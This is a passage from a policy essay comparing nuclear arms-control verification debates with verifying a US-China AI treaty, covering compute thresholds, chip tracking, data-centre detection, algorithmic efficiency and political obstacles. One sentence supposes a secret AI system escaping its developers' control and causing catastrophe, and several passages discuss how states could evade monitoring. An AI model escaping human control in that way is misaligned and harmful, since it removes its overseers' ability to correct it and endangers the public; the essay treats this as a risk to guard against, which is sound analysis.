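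In the debate on New START, Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, said that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under START I, and did not restore the permanent American monitors at a Russian missile factory. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, answered that Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale without being detected. Rejecting the treaty would also have left the United States without inspections at Russian bases, because those had ended when START I expired a year earlier.

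Inhofe proposed an amendment to increase the number of inspections. The standard was attainable, but the amendment would have required renegotiating the treaty with Russia, and the Senate rejected it.

In the main bargain, Kyl pressed President Obama for more money to maintain and modernise the American arsenal, and Obama planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the weapons laboratories and factories. Kyl still voted no, but Lamar Alexander of Tennessee cited the plan as one of his reasons for voting yes. Obama also assured senators that the treaty would not limit American missile defences.

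Thirteen Republicans voted for New START. Seven of them, including Lugar, Snowe and Susan Collins, had voted against the test ban in 1999, and the other six had not yet entered the Senate. The seven did not demand perfect verification of every treaty. They accepted New START, whose limits inspectors could only partly check, when it let the United States keep a large arsenal and came with money to maintain it. Spending alone does not explain the difference, since the government was already spending about $4.5 billion a year on stockpile stewardship in 1999. But unlike the test ban, New START did not require senators to trust that programme indefinitely.

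The president's reputation may also matter. Soon after the 1999 vote, a speaker quoted by the Arms Control Association said that Nixon, Ford, Reagan and Bush had found it much easier to deal with the Senate on arms control. Senators who worry about being too trusting may find it easier to follow a president known for distrusting Moscow. Reagan's INF Treaty and the second President Bush's Moscow Treaty both passed easily. But these presidents also negotiated different treaties, so it is hard to tell from the votes how much reputation mattered. The Senate also approved START II by a wide margin under Clinton, although the first President Bush had signed it.

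## What an AI treaty could and could not verify

The United States and China have no treaty limiting AI. In September 2026 their officials discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western scholars (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), argued that verification could help the two countries cooperate on more of the risks they share. Other researchers have drafted limits and studied how states could check compliance. Their work can help show whether the first two premises would hold for AI: that no feasible monitoring could meet the standard, and that the standard is stricter than security requires.

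Monitoring could probably find the largest undeclared AI projects, but it could not prove that nobody is running a small one. Monitoring for nuclear tests has the same limit. However, the physics that determines which nuclear tests are useful does not change, while the computing needed for a given AI result keeps falling.

### How large training runs leave traces

Developers train an AI model by running calculations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A training run of 10^25 FLOP involves ten million billion billion of these steps.

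A compute threshold limits the total compute used to train a model. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, though compute does not measure danger directly. Compute is also easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because it requires physical machines.

The usual unit for counting these machines is the H100, a specialised chip made by the American company Nvidia. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. The length of a training run is then

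time = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A facility with that many chips is hard to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that it uses about 10 megawatts of electricity continuously. It also needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size and visible in satellite photographs. The paper cites a program for recognising data centres in such photographs, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

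New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialized memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips leaving the chip factories, as START I inspectors counted missiles leaving missile plants.

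Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But it located the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total, as it looked only for large and visible ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden project, but it is not evidence that one exists.

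### The Oxford proposal

In July 2025, researchers led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the most detailed study of what states could verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reached three main findings:

- States could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. They could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.
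- Some activities would remain very hard to verify for both technical and political reasons, especially the behaviour of AI in weapons and other mobile devices.
- Research and policy changes now could make later verification cheaper and less threatening to national secrets.

Their estimates for particular kinds of agreement vary widely:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
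|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The data-centre scheme is meant to let a state prove that it followed the rules without revealing what it computed. Devices in the state's data centre would record a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data passing through. The string does not reveal the data, but it lets anyone who later receives the data confirm that nobody has changed it. The state would submit the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and secured. Programs there would check the data against the treaty's rules, and only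 the result would leave the neutral centre.

As with the "information barrier" for nuclear warheads, inspectors would have to trust the machine. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest adding simpler devices outside the AI chips. The two sides could inspect these devices or manufacture them together using older technology. The devices might take only several months to design and install, while building new functions into the chips would take years.

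To make the problem harder, the researchers assumed that developers could spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that a treaty might cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Even under these assumptions, they are optimistic about verifying data centres if there is political will, though they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of recording commitments on a large scale. The scheme checks only the data centres that inspectors know about, so states would still need satellites and spies to find undeclared ones.

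### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

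These limits are low enough that the treaty would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could still use existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and use police and intelligence agencies to locate old ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold but about five years to reach the upper one, so the rule leaves a wide margin before anyone outside the system could train a prohibited model.

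The draft also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or undermine the treaty's verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if it took effect today. They accept that it might still fail if a member government ran a secret project or a country outside the agreement built superintelligence first.

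The first premise holds for the draft's central rule if verification means proving full compliance. By the formula above, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A facility much too small for satellites to recognise reliably could therefore break the limit in a few weeks or months, so the coalition would depend on knowing where the chips were. But the people who chose this limit want the treaty. President Clinton likewise wanted the zero-yield test ban and was the source of its strictest rule.

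Other supporters of a treaty would set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a threshold above which training runs would be banned. One put it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25, and two at 10^27. Scher and colleagues defend the lowest figure by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Since supporters of a treaty differ by a factor of a thousand, it is hard to call any one of their limits obviously stricter than security requires.

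### What remains hard to verify

Koopmanschap and Barten consider three tasks: monitoring chips at declared sites, keeping new chips from going to undeclared sites, and finding the chips already there. They expect the first two to remain possible even if much smaller projects become dangerous. The authorities could cut the power to a declared site if monitoring failed, and halt chip production if tracking failed, but they would have no comparable fallback for a facility that nobody has found.

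They judge that undeclared facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Below that size, the number of candidates grows quickly. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They could not rule out a government concealing a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

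These figures are uncertain in both directions. The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten give no overall probability of detection, because it depends on secret capabilities. They also do not address what would happen after a discovery, which was Malcolm Wallop's main concern about Soviet violations.

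Declared sites look easier to verify. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can reveal undeclared training in a declared data centre, and that evading detection took nearly twice as much computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a verification system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, because a careful cheater will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. Suppose monitors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites, 90 per cent of diversions of new chips and 40 per cent of hidden facilities. The system's chance of catching a careful cheater is then 40 per cent, and better monitoring of declared sites would not raise that chance.

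Milburn and Watman were more optimistic about SALT II because the Soviet Union would have had to hide every stage of a new missile's development. Their reasoning applies to AI too, but only within a single route. A hidden data centre needs chips, electricity and staff. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − 0.3)^3 = 0.66.

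So a facility that satellites could easily miss might still be more likely than not to be detected. The numbers are invented, and the chances of detection may not be independent, since a government that hides its chips well probably hides its staff well too.

Research is harder to monitor than computing because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and no unusual building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking on research, including several aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by priority, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so the ranking indicates which methods look promising but not how often they would work.

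Developers can also make a model more capable after its original training, by training it further or letting it do more calculation before it answers. Many of the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024 gained much of their ability in these ways. A limit on the original training run would not cover such improvements, so the draft agreement sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training. The lower limit is harder to monitor, and it does not cover the calculation a model does when people use it. Scher and colleagues warn that a breakthrough in either method could endanger the agreement with little notice.

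### A fixed limit covers less each year

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a result that takes F₀ today will take

F = F₀ / g^t

after t years. For a result that needs 10^25 FLOP today, the requirement in two years depends heavily on g:

| Yearly improvement (g) | Compute needed after two years |
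|---|---|
| None (1) | 10^25 FLOP |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the sixfold rate as its central estimate, but found the evidence consistent with anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

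To reach this estimate, they first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its algorithms b:

C = k log F + b.

The number k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained by the same method gives an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b, the part of capability that doesn't come from compute, rose by about 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore cut compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year without losing capability.

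Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Meta's first two model families gave yearly improvements of about fivefold and fourfold, but the third gave twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed, without enough data to check, that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs.

Even the lower rates are a serious problem for monitoring. If a result takes 100,000 chips today, the same result in the same time would take about 11,000 chips in two years at the threefold rate and 2,800 at the sixfold rate. The project would shrink from a size that is hard to hide to one near or below the smallest that open researchers can reliably find. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

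Monitors of an AI treaty would have to find facilities several times smaller each year to keep up. Nuclear monitors did not face this problem, and their work became easier over time, as Hans Bethe had predicted.

A treaty could lower its compute threshold every year, but this would bring in more and more ordinary users. Scher and colleagues expect that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. They propose banning the research behind that progress to keep the threshold useful. The limit on compute is the easiest part of their treaty to check, but over time it would depend on limits to research, which are much harder to check.

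### Would undetected violations matter?

Harold Brown defended SALT II by arguing that cheating too small to detect would also be too small to matter. Whether that argument holds for AI depends on what a government could do with a small hidden project.

Someone who thinks that even a small lead in AI could be decisive has good reason to demand a very high chance of detection. In the earlier example, where a cheater stood to gain 1 or lose 4, a detection probability just above 20 per cent was enough to deter cheating. If the prospect of lasting dominance through AI raised the gain to 50, the probability would have to exceed about 93 per cent. A government that had achieved dominance might also have little to fear from punishment, so monitors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

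Monitors could have very little time to detect a prohibited AI training run, which may last only a month or two. American intelligence took about 18 months to notice the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which was still far from ready to operate. Monitors would therefore probably need to find the training facility while its owner was building it.

Deterrence also works badly against accidents. A government could start a secret AI project expecting no harm, and the system might then escape its developers' control and cause a catastrophe. Other countries would suffer whether or not the cheater gained anything, so they would want to find every such project, not just enough of them to deter cheating.

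Past treaties suggest that governments demand stricter verification when they see more at stake. Harack and colleagues note that states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Given AI's potential strategic value, Harack and colleagues expect states to want much greater certainty about compliance with an AI treaty.

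The opposing view is that advanced AI will continue to need very large computing resources, so a small hidden project could not catch up. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* described Plan A, a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. A government that hid 100,000 of the world's 20.2 million leading chips would have 0.5 per cent of the total, and would need a large advantage in algorithms to compensate.

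This argument is much stronger for a slowdown than for a halt. Under a slowdown, the declared projects keep improving and stay ahead of the hidden one, but the draft agreement would make them stop at 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the legal limit, in less than ten months. The undetected cheating that Milburn and Watman feared under SALT II would have added about 4 per cent to the permitted number of launchers. More compute does not guarantee a proportionally better model, and the hidden project would still need data and skilled staff, but nobody could dismiss a thousandfold violation as militarily insignificant.

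*Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes a less ambitious treaty that would need less certainty. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could otherwise continue as before. This would appeal to both if each wanted to avoid surprises and neither expected a lead to last. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front would have little reason to warn its rival. Whether limited monitoring is enough therefore depends on a forecast about AI, just as the debate over low-yield nuclear tests depended on a judgement about their military value.

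A strict standard also has to be compared with having no treaty. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some government starts a secret project, monitoring stops 70 per cent of such projects, and one that continues has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from cheating is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6 per cent. Raising the chance of stopping a project to 95 per cent would reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. If that is roughly the risk without a treaty, rejecting the weaker system to hold out for the stronger one would be a bad mistake.

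But a government that expects to win the race and control what it builds would not accept the 10 per cent. It would compare the treaty with winning, and a 30 per cent chance of missing a rival's secret project might then be a sincere and sufficient reason to refuse the treaty.

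## Could opponents of an AI treaty use the same argument?

Opponents of an AI treaty could argue that nobody can verify it, and a few already do. The accusation that this is a tactic would hold only if they would oppose the treaty even with monitoring that met their standard, and if their demand defeated it. Nobody can properly test either condition yet, because neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a treaty that limits AI. The US officials who spoke against limits in the autumn of 2026 mostly objected to the limits themselves and said little about verification.

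### Who says that limits on AI cannot be verified

The most direct statement comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, wrote that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against a hostile government, and that nobody can see as much of its AI as verification requires. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They also wrote that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

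The legal brief example is a good argument against a treaty on how people use AI, but it has little force against a limit on training compute, which applies before anyone uses the model. The list of inputs mixes very different things, since a trained model is a file that someone can copy, while a large data centre is visible from space.

As evidence, Dodge and Hochberg point to leaks in American export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show that chips escape controls that China has strong reasons to evade. A treaty might work better because China would have agreed to help track the chips, but Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. They argue that American law would hold American companies to the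 treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it.

Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, including "the chips already in the wild". That would also require knowing where the chips are. A blockade needs less access to China than inspections do, because it starts by restricting sales by a few allied firms. Still, anyone who thinks governments can track chips well enough to withhold them can't easily claim that chips are impossible to monitor.

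The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the phrase "almost impossible", based on a conversation with one of them. It is still fair to treat the view as theirs, because they edited that section and write elsewhere in the paper that proprietary models make effective verification impossible.

These opponents would probably reject even a treaty that inspectors could verify. Part of their case does depend on cheating, since they think China wants to slow others down while it speeds up. A well-verified halt would prevent that and preserve the American lead. But they also believe that the two countries' goals are fundamentally opposed and that the United States must go as fast as possible. They state these reasons openly, as Malcolm Wallop did in 1983, so verification is not a pretext for them.

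Gordon Chang, a lawyer and critic of China, made a shorter version of the argument on NewsNation in May 2026, hours before President Trump arrived in Beijing. According to Political Bytes' *AI Policy Would Be 'Impossible to Enforce Against China,' Gordon Chang Says* (2026), a summary from a site that describes itself as an AI-powered newsroom, Chang said that international cooperation sounded good but "in practice, it's not going to work". His complaint was about enforcement, and better detection would not help if nobody could make China comply. He also wanted American companies to race ahead and set the world's standards, which is a reason to reject limits however well they could be verified.

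The Daily Wire's opinion article *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* made a more precise objection to the Vermont senator's proposal for a global pause. "China does not need to cheat for Sanders's idea to fail," it argued, because Beijing might exempt military research, dispute American measurements or decide that a model fell below the threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union had this kind of dispute over the SS-25 missile. Careful definitions would reduce the problem for AI but not remove it. The article also objected that a pause would give away American leadership, though it accepted guardrails for the largest models.

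### Objections to restraint itself

Trump's objection was broader and would apply even to a treaty with perfect monitoring. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a fuller account, reports that he called the technology almost entirely positive, though he said it needed care, and promised not to let anyone stifle it.

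Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the American side in talks with China on AI. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes him as saying on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Five days later, The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported that Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thought China "very unlikely to join a global agreement".

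Both men were predicting what China would do, not assessing what monitors could detect. Bessent's words could mean that China would refuse to sign, which would make verification irrelevant to his objection. They could also mean that China would sign and then continue in secret, and good monitoring would answer at least part of that objection.

Some officials might also demand very strict verification because they fear losing the race. In June Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, were also worried about China eroding the American lead. Someone who believes this has an honest reason to fear even a small hidden project. None of the three called for impossible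 verification in these statements, so the statements are not evidence that anyone is using such a demand as a pretext.

Opponents of regulation also accuse the other side of bad faith. Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had called for pacing AI development, to slow down on their own. If they would not, he said, their demands for regulation were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Even if he is right about their commercial interests, an agreement may still be needed.

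Supporters in Congress have asked for verification. In September, 17 senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China that included "technological verification", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that all were Democrats and that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause.

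Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants a treaty that would ban AI systems from improving themselves and let monitors into the leading laboratories. Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor* reports that he asked three Chinese companies whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental body. He did not expect full answers, and he conceded that a treaty was unlikely any time soon.

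### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. By 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

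Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve such discussions. But Chan called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

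After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no means of checking compliance. Devising one would be hard, since Harack and colleagues found AI in weapons among the hardest things to verify.

The administration has therefore welcomed a promise that nobody can check while opposing global rules in general. The Senate similarly approved the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification of its own. The summit promise requires little change if both armed forces want humans in control anyway, so it's weak evidence of what the US government would demand from a treaty that stopped American companies from training new models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

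### Daley's loop

Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, thinks that an AI agreement could fail over verification even if both governments wanted it. His August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, which describes the treaty on declaring large training runs, makes the argument in four steps:

1. Fear of espionage limits access. A monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing in a crisis, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do secret work. Each government therefore restricts what the other may see.
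2. Limited access leaves doubt. With less information, monitors are less sure that a declared run stayed within the rules.
3. Doubt supports stricter demands. Politicians and security agencies whose consent the agreement needs can point to the remaining uncertainty and ask for more assurance.
4. Stricter demands need more access, which brings back the fear of espionage.

Daley argues that AI speeds up this loop. Better analysis helps monitors spot violations, but it also helps them work out a laboratory's schedule from records that look harmless. A government handing over data today must also consider what a rival's future systems might extract from it. So a better monitoring tool can make the inspected side less willing to cooperate.

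Some of the steps are well documented. Daley takes the conflict between transparency and secrecy from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and the idea that what counts as adequate verification is a political decision from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. The claim that the steps reinforce one another is his own, and he offers it as a warning about what could happen.

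His opening example, the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections, supports only part of it. Fear of espionage limited what the Soviets offered, and those limits left doubt. But Kennedy reduced his demands over time, and the negotiations still failed.

The loop may also settle down by itself. Suppose that Washington asks for ten extra inspections, and that Beijing responds by withholding other data worth k times as much assurance. Washington asks for enough new inspections to replace that data, Beijing withholds more, and so on. The total that Washington asks for is

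10 × (1 + k + k² + ...) = 10 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1.

The requests stop at 20 inspections if k is 0.5 and at 100 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, they never stop. Nobody has measured k, and real negotiators do not follow a formula. But the loop makes an agreement impossible only if each demand provokes a large enough reaction.

### Where the loop could break

Espionage is less of a concern if monitors can check compliance without learning much else, which Daley calls "filterability". The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and the inspected side could check what the monitors had collected and kept. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but he acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile government.

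Some monitoring needs no access to sites. Satellites counted Soviet missile silos without Soviet help, and they can find large data centres. If the main worry is a hidden facility, more data from declared sites will do little to resolve it. A government that wanted more assurance would do better to spend money on intelligence, which does not require the other side's consent.

Doubts about verifying a treaty do not always lead to demands for stricter verification. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START despite such doubts, after presidents offered other concessions, such as less intrusive inspections in the United States and more money for the American arsenal.

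A government that demands more access may also back down when it has to grant the same access at home. The Reagan administration did so in 1987, partly from fear of Soviet espionage, after Moscow accepted its demand for sweeping missile inspections. That fear led to a weaker standard and a signed treaty, the opposite of the outcome in Daley's loop. The same could happen with AI, because Americans who want inspectors in every Chinese laboratory would have to accept Chinese inspectors at OpenAI.

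Daley assumes that both sides want an agreement. If one does not, it can refuse at the start, without any loop.

### Who could block an agreement

The 17 senators who wrote to Trump would need 50 more votes to approve a treaty, but the Senate's two-thirds rule doesn't apply to other international agreements. In 1972 Congress approved the SALT I missile freeze by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Presidents also make some agreements on their own authority.

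American law limits the second route. The act that created ACDA requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers limits on commercial data centres. An agreement made on the president's authority alone is also easier to abandon. President Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which included extensive inspections, without a treaty vote, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. China would have reason to hesitate before opening its laboratories in return for a promise that the next president might drop.

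| | Nuclear test ban in 1999 | An AI agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| Possible forms | Treaty | Treaty, agreement approved by Congress, or executive agreement |
| Approval needed in Washington | Two thirds of senators voting | Two thirds of senators, a majority of each house, or the president alone |
| Who runs what inspectors would check | Governments | Mostly companies, but also armed forces and intelligence agencies |
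| Secrets that inspectors might learn | Weapons research | Trained models, training methods and secret government work |

With no Senate vote to win, doubts about verification would matter mainly to the president and a few advisers. An official could make an impossible demand in a private meeting and stop an agreement before the public heard of it. Outsiders might not learn why for decades. Historians know what Nixon thought about banning multiple warheads from a record of his telephone call with Kissinger, not from a Senate debate about his motives.

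Companies could resist too. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that they have commercial reasons to oppose costly verification. It adds that governments often lack the expertise and legal authority to make companies disclose how their models work.

The United States would struggle today to supply its own share of the information. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary, Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Congress could pass one, but bills on the subject have stalled. Lee and Hedlin also note that China has no single specialised agency for AI safety, and they expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

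AI companies would not necessarily oppose a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a July statement by more than a thousand AI employees asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. A company that supports such work may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. In 1997 American companies gained protection from warrantless chemical weapons inspections, which suggests that lawmakers can meet some of these objections without abandoning inspections.

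Security agencies would have a conflict of interest, because they would help judge whether monitoring was good enough while using computers that inspectors might want to examine. Van der Vink and Paine complained of a similar conflict over the test ban. The agencies might be right to refuse inspectors access, since inspectors don't need to read military plans to count chips. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a refusal was necessary or just convenient, because much of the evidence would be secret.

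The Chinese government could block an agreement by refusing access. Chatham House says Beijing cannot accept provisions that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Either government could use this to shift the blame for a failed agreement. Washington could demand that access, expecting a refusal, and then blame China. Beijing could propose a broad agreement without inspections, expecting Washington to refuse, and then blame the United States. There is no public evidence that either has done this with AI. A useful test of good faith would be whether the government making the proposal had prepared its own companies and agencies for the same inspections.

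The fourth premise does not currently hold for AI. Trump opposes global rules, the United States has not proposed a limit, and China resists the access that a limit might require. A demand for impossible verification could still discourage officials from drafting a treaty, but at present it would be at most one of several obstacles.

### Four remedies and the evidence for them

Negotiators can prevent demands from growing by agreeing on the verification standard before they negotiate the text. For AI, they would have to specify how large a hidden training run monitors must detect, with what probability and how soon. Daley adds that the two sides should agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the response will be.

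American law already does something similar for foreign investment. A committee called CFIUS can require companies to reduce risks to national security. By law, its agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a writer who worked on such agreements. But CFIUS deals with companies that need the government's approval, and the United States has no such power over China.

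The record in arms control is discouraging. Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law, and only four years later the Reagan administration announced a stricter standard. The first Bush administration put off further limits on testing even after Moscow had met the original demand.

A numerical standard is harder to reinterpret, but it gives critics a specific figure to attack. Harold Brown, for example, expected von Hippel and Levi's figure to embarrass any president who accepted it. Agreeing on a number beforehand would at least let the public see when someone changed it.

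Joint technical trials have a better record. Daley cites the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban treaty's monitoring system. Its work shows that scientists from rival countries can design a system before their governments are ready to sign. Daley warns that the group worked within existing arms control institutions and that there won't be twenty years to do the same for AI. He suggests short rounds of trials that begin unofficially or in parallel in each country.

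Testers would need to run many trials. Hafemeister, in *Summing Up*, a chapter on the test ban treaty from about 1997, wrote that ten successful tests of a warhead would still leave a 30 per cent chance that it was less than 90 per cent reliable. Tests of monitoring systems have the same kind of problem. A system that catches 90 per cent of hidden training runs will catch ten out of ten about 35 per cent of the time. Testers need 22 trials in a row without a miss to show with 90 per cent confidence that a system catches at least 90 per cent of runs, and 230 to show that it catches at least 99 per cent. Even testing whether a system meets a demand for near certainty would therefore be expensive.

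Trials can produce a good monitoring system without winning votes for a treaty. The test ban treaty's monitoring network correctly located the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake offshore, but the Senate rejected the treaty two years later, mostly for reasons that seismologists could not address.

Independent tests can correct exaggerated claims about evasion, as small explosions in Nevada did for one of Teller's claims about decoupling. Tests should produce results faster for AI because they don't require digging a cavity. In the study of power meters, for example, researchers tried to disguise a training run.

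Daley wants such tests to disclose their funding, state the range of uncertainty and let other teams repeat them. He would leave the most sensitive work to a panel that both sides trust, so that published results don't show governments how to cheat. The panel is the weak point, because a government that distrusts its rival may also distrust the rival's experts. Money is another problem. Lee and Hedlin report that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

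Timing matters too. The scientific societies' joint statement on the test ban came out three weeks after Kyl, by his own count, had enough votes to defeat the treaty.

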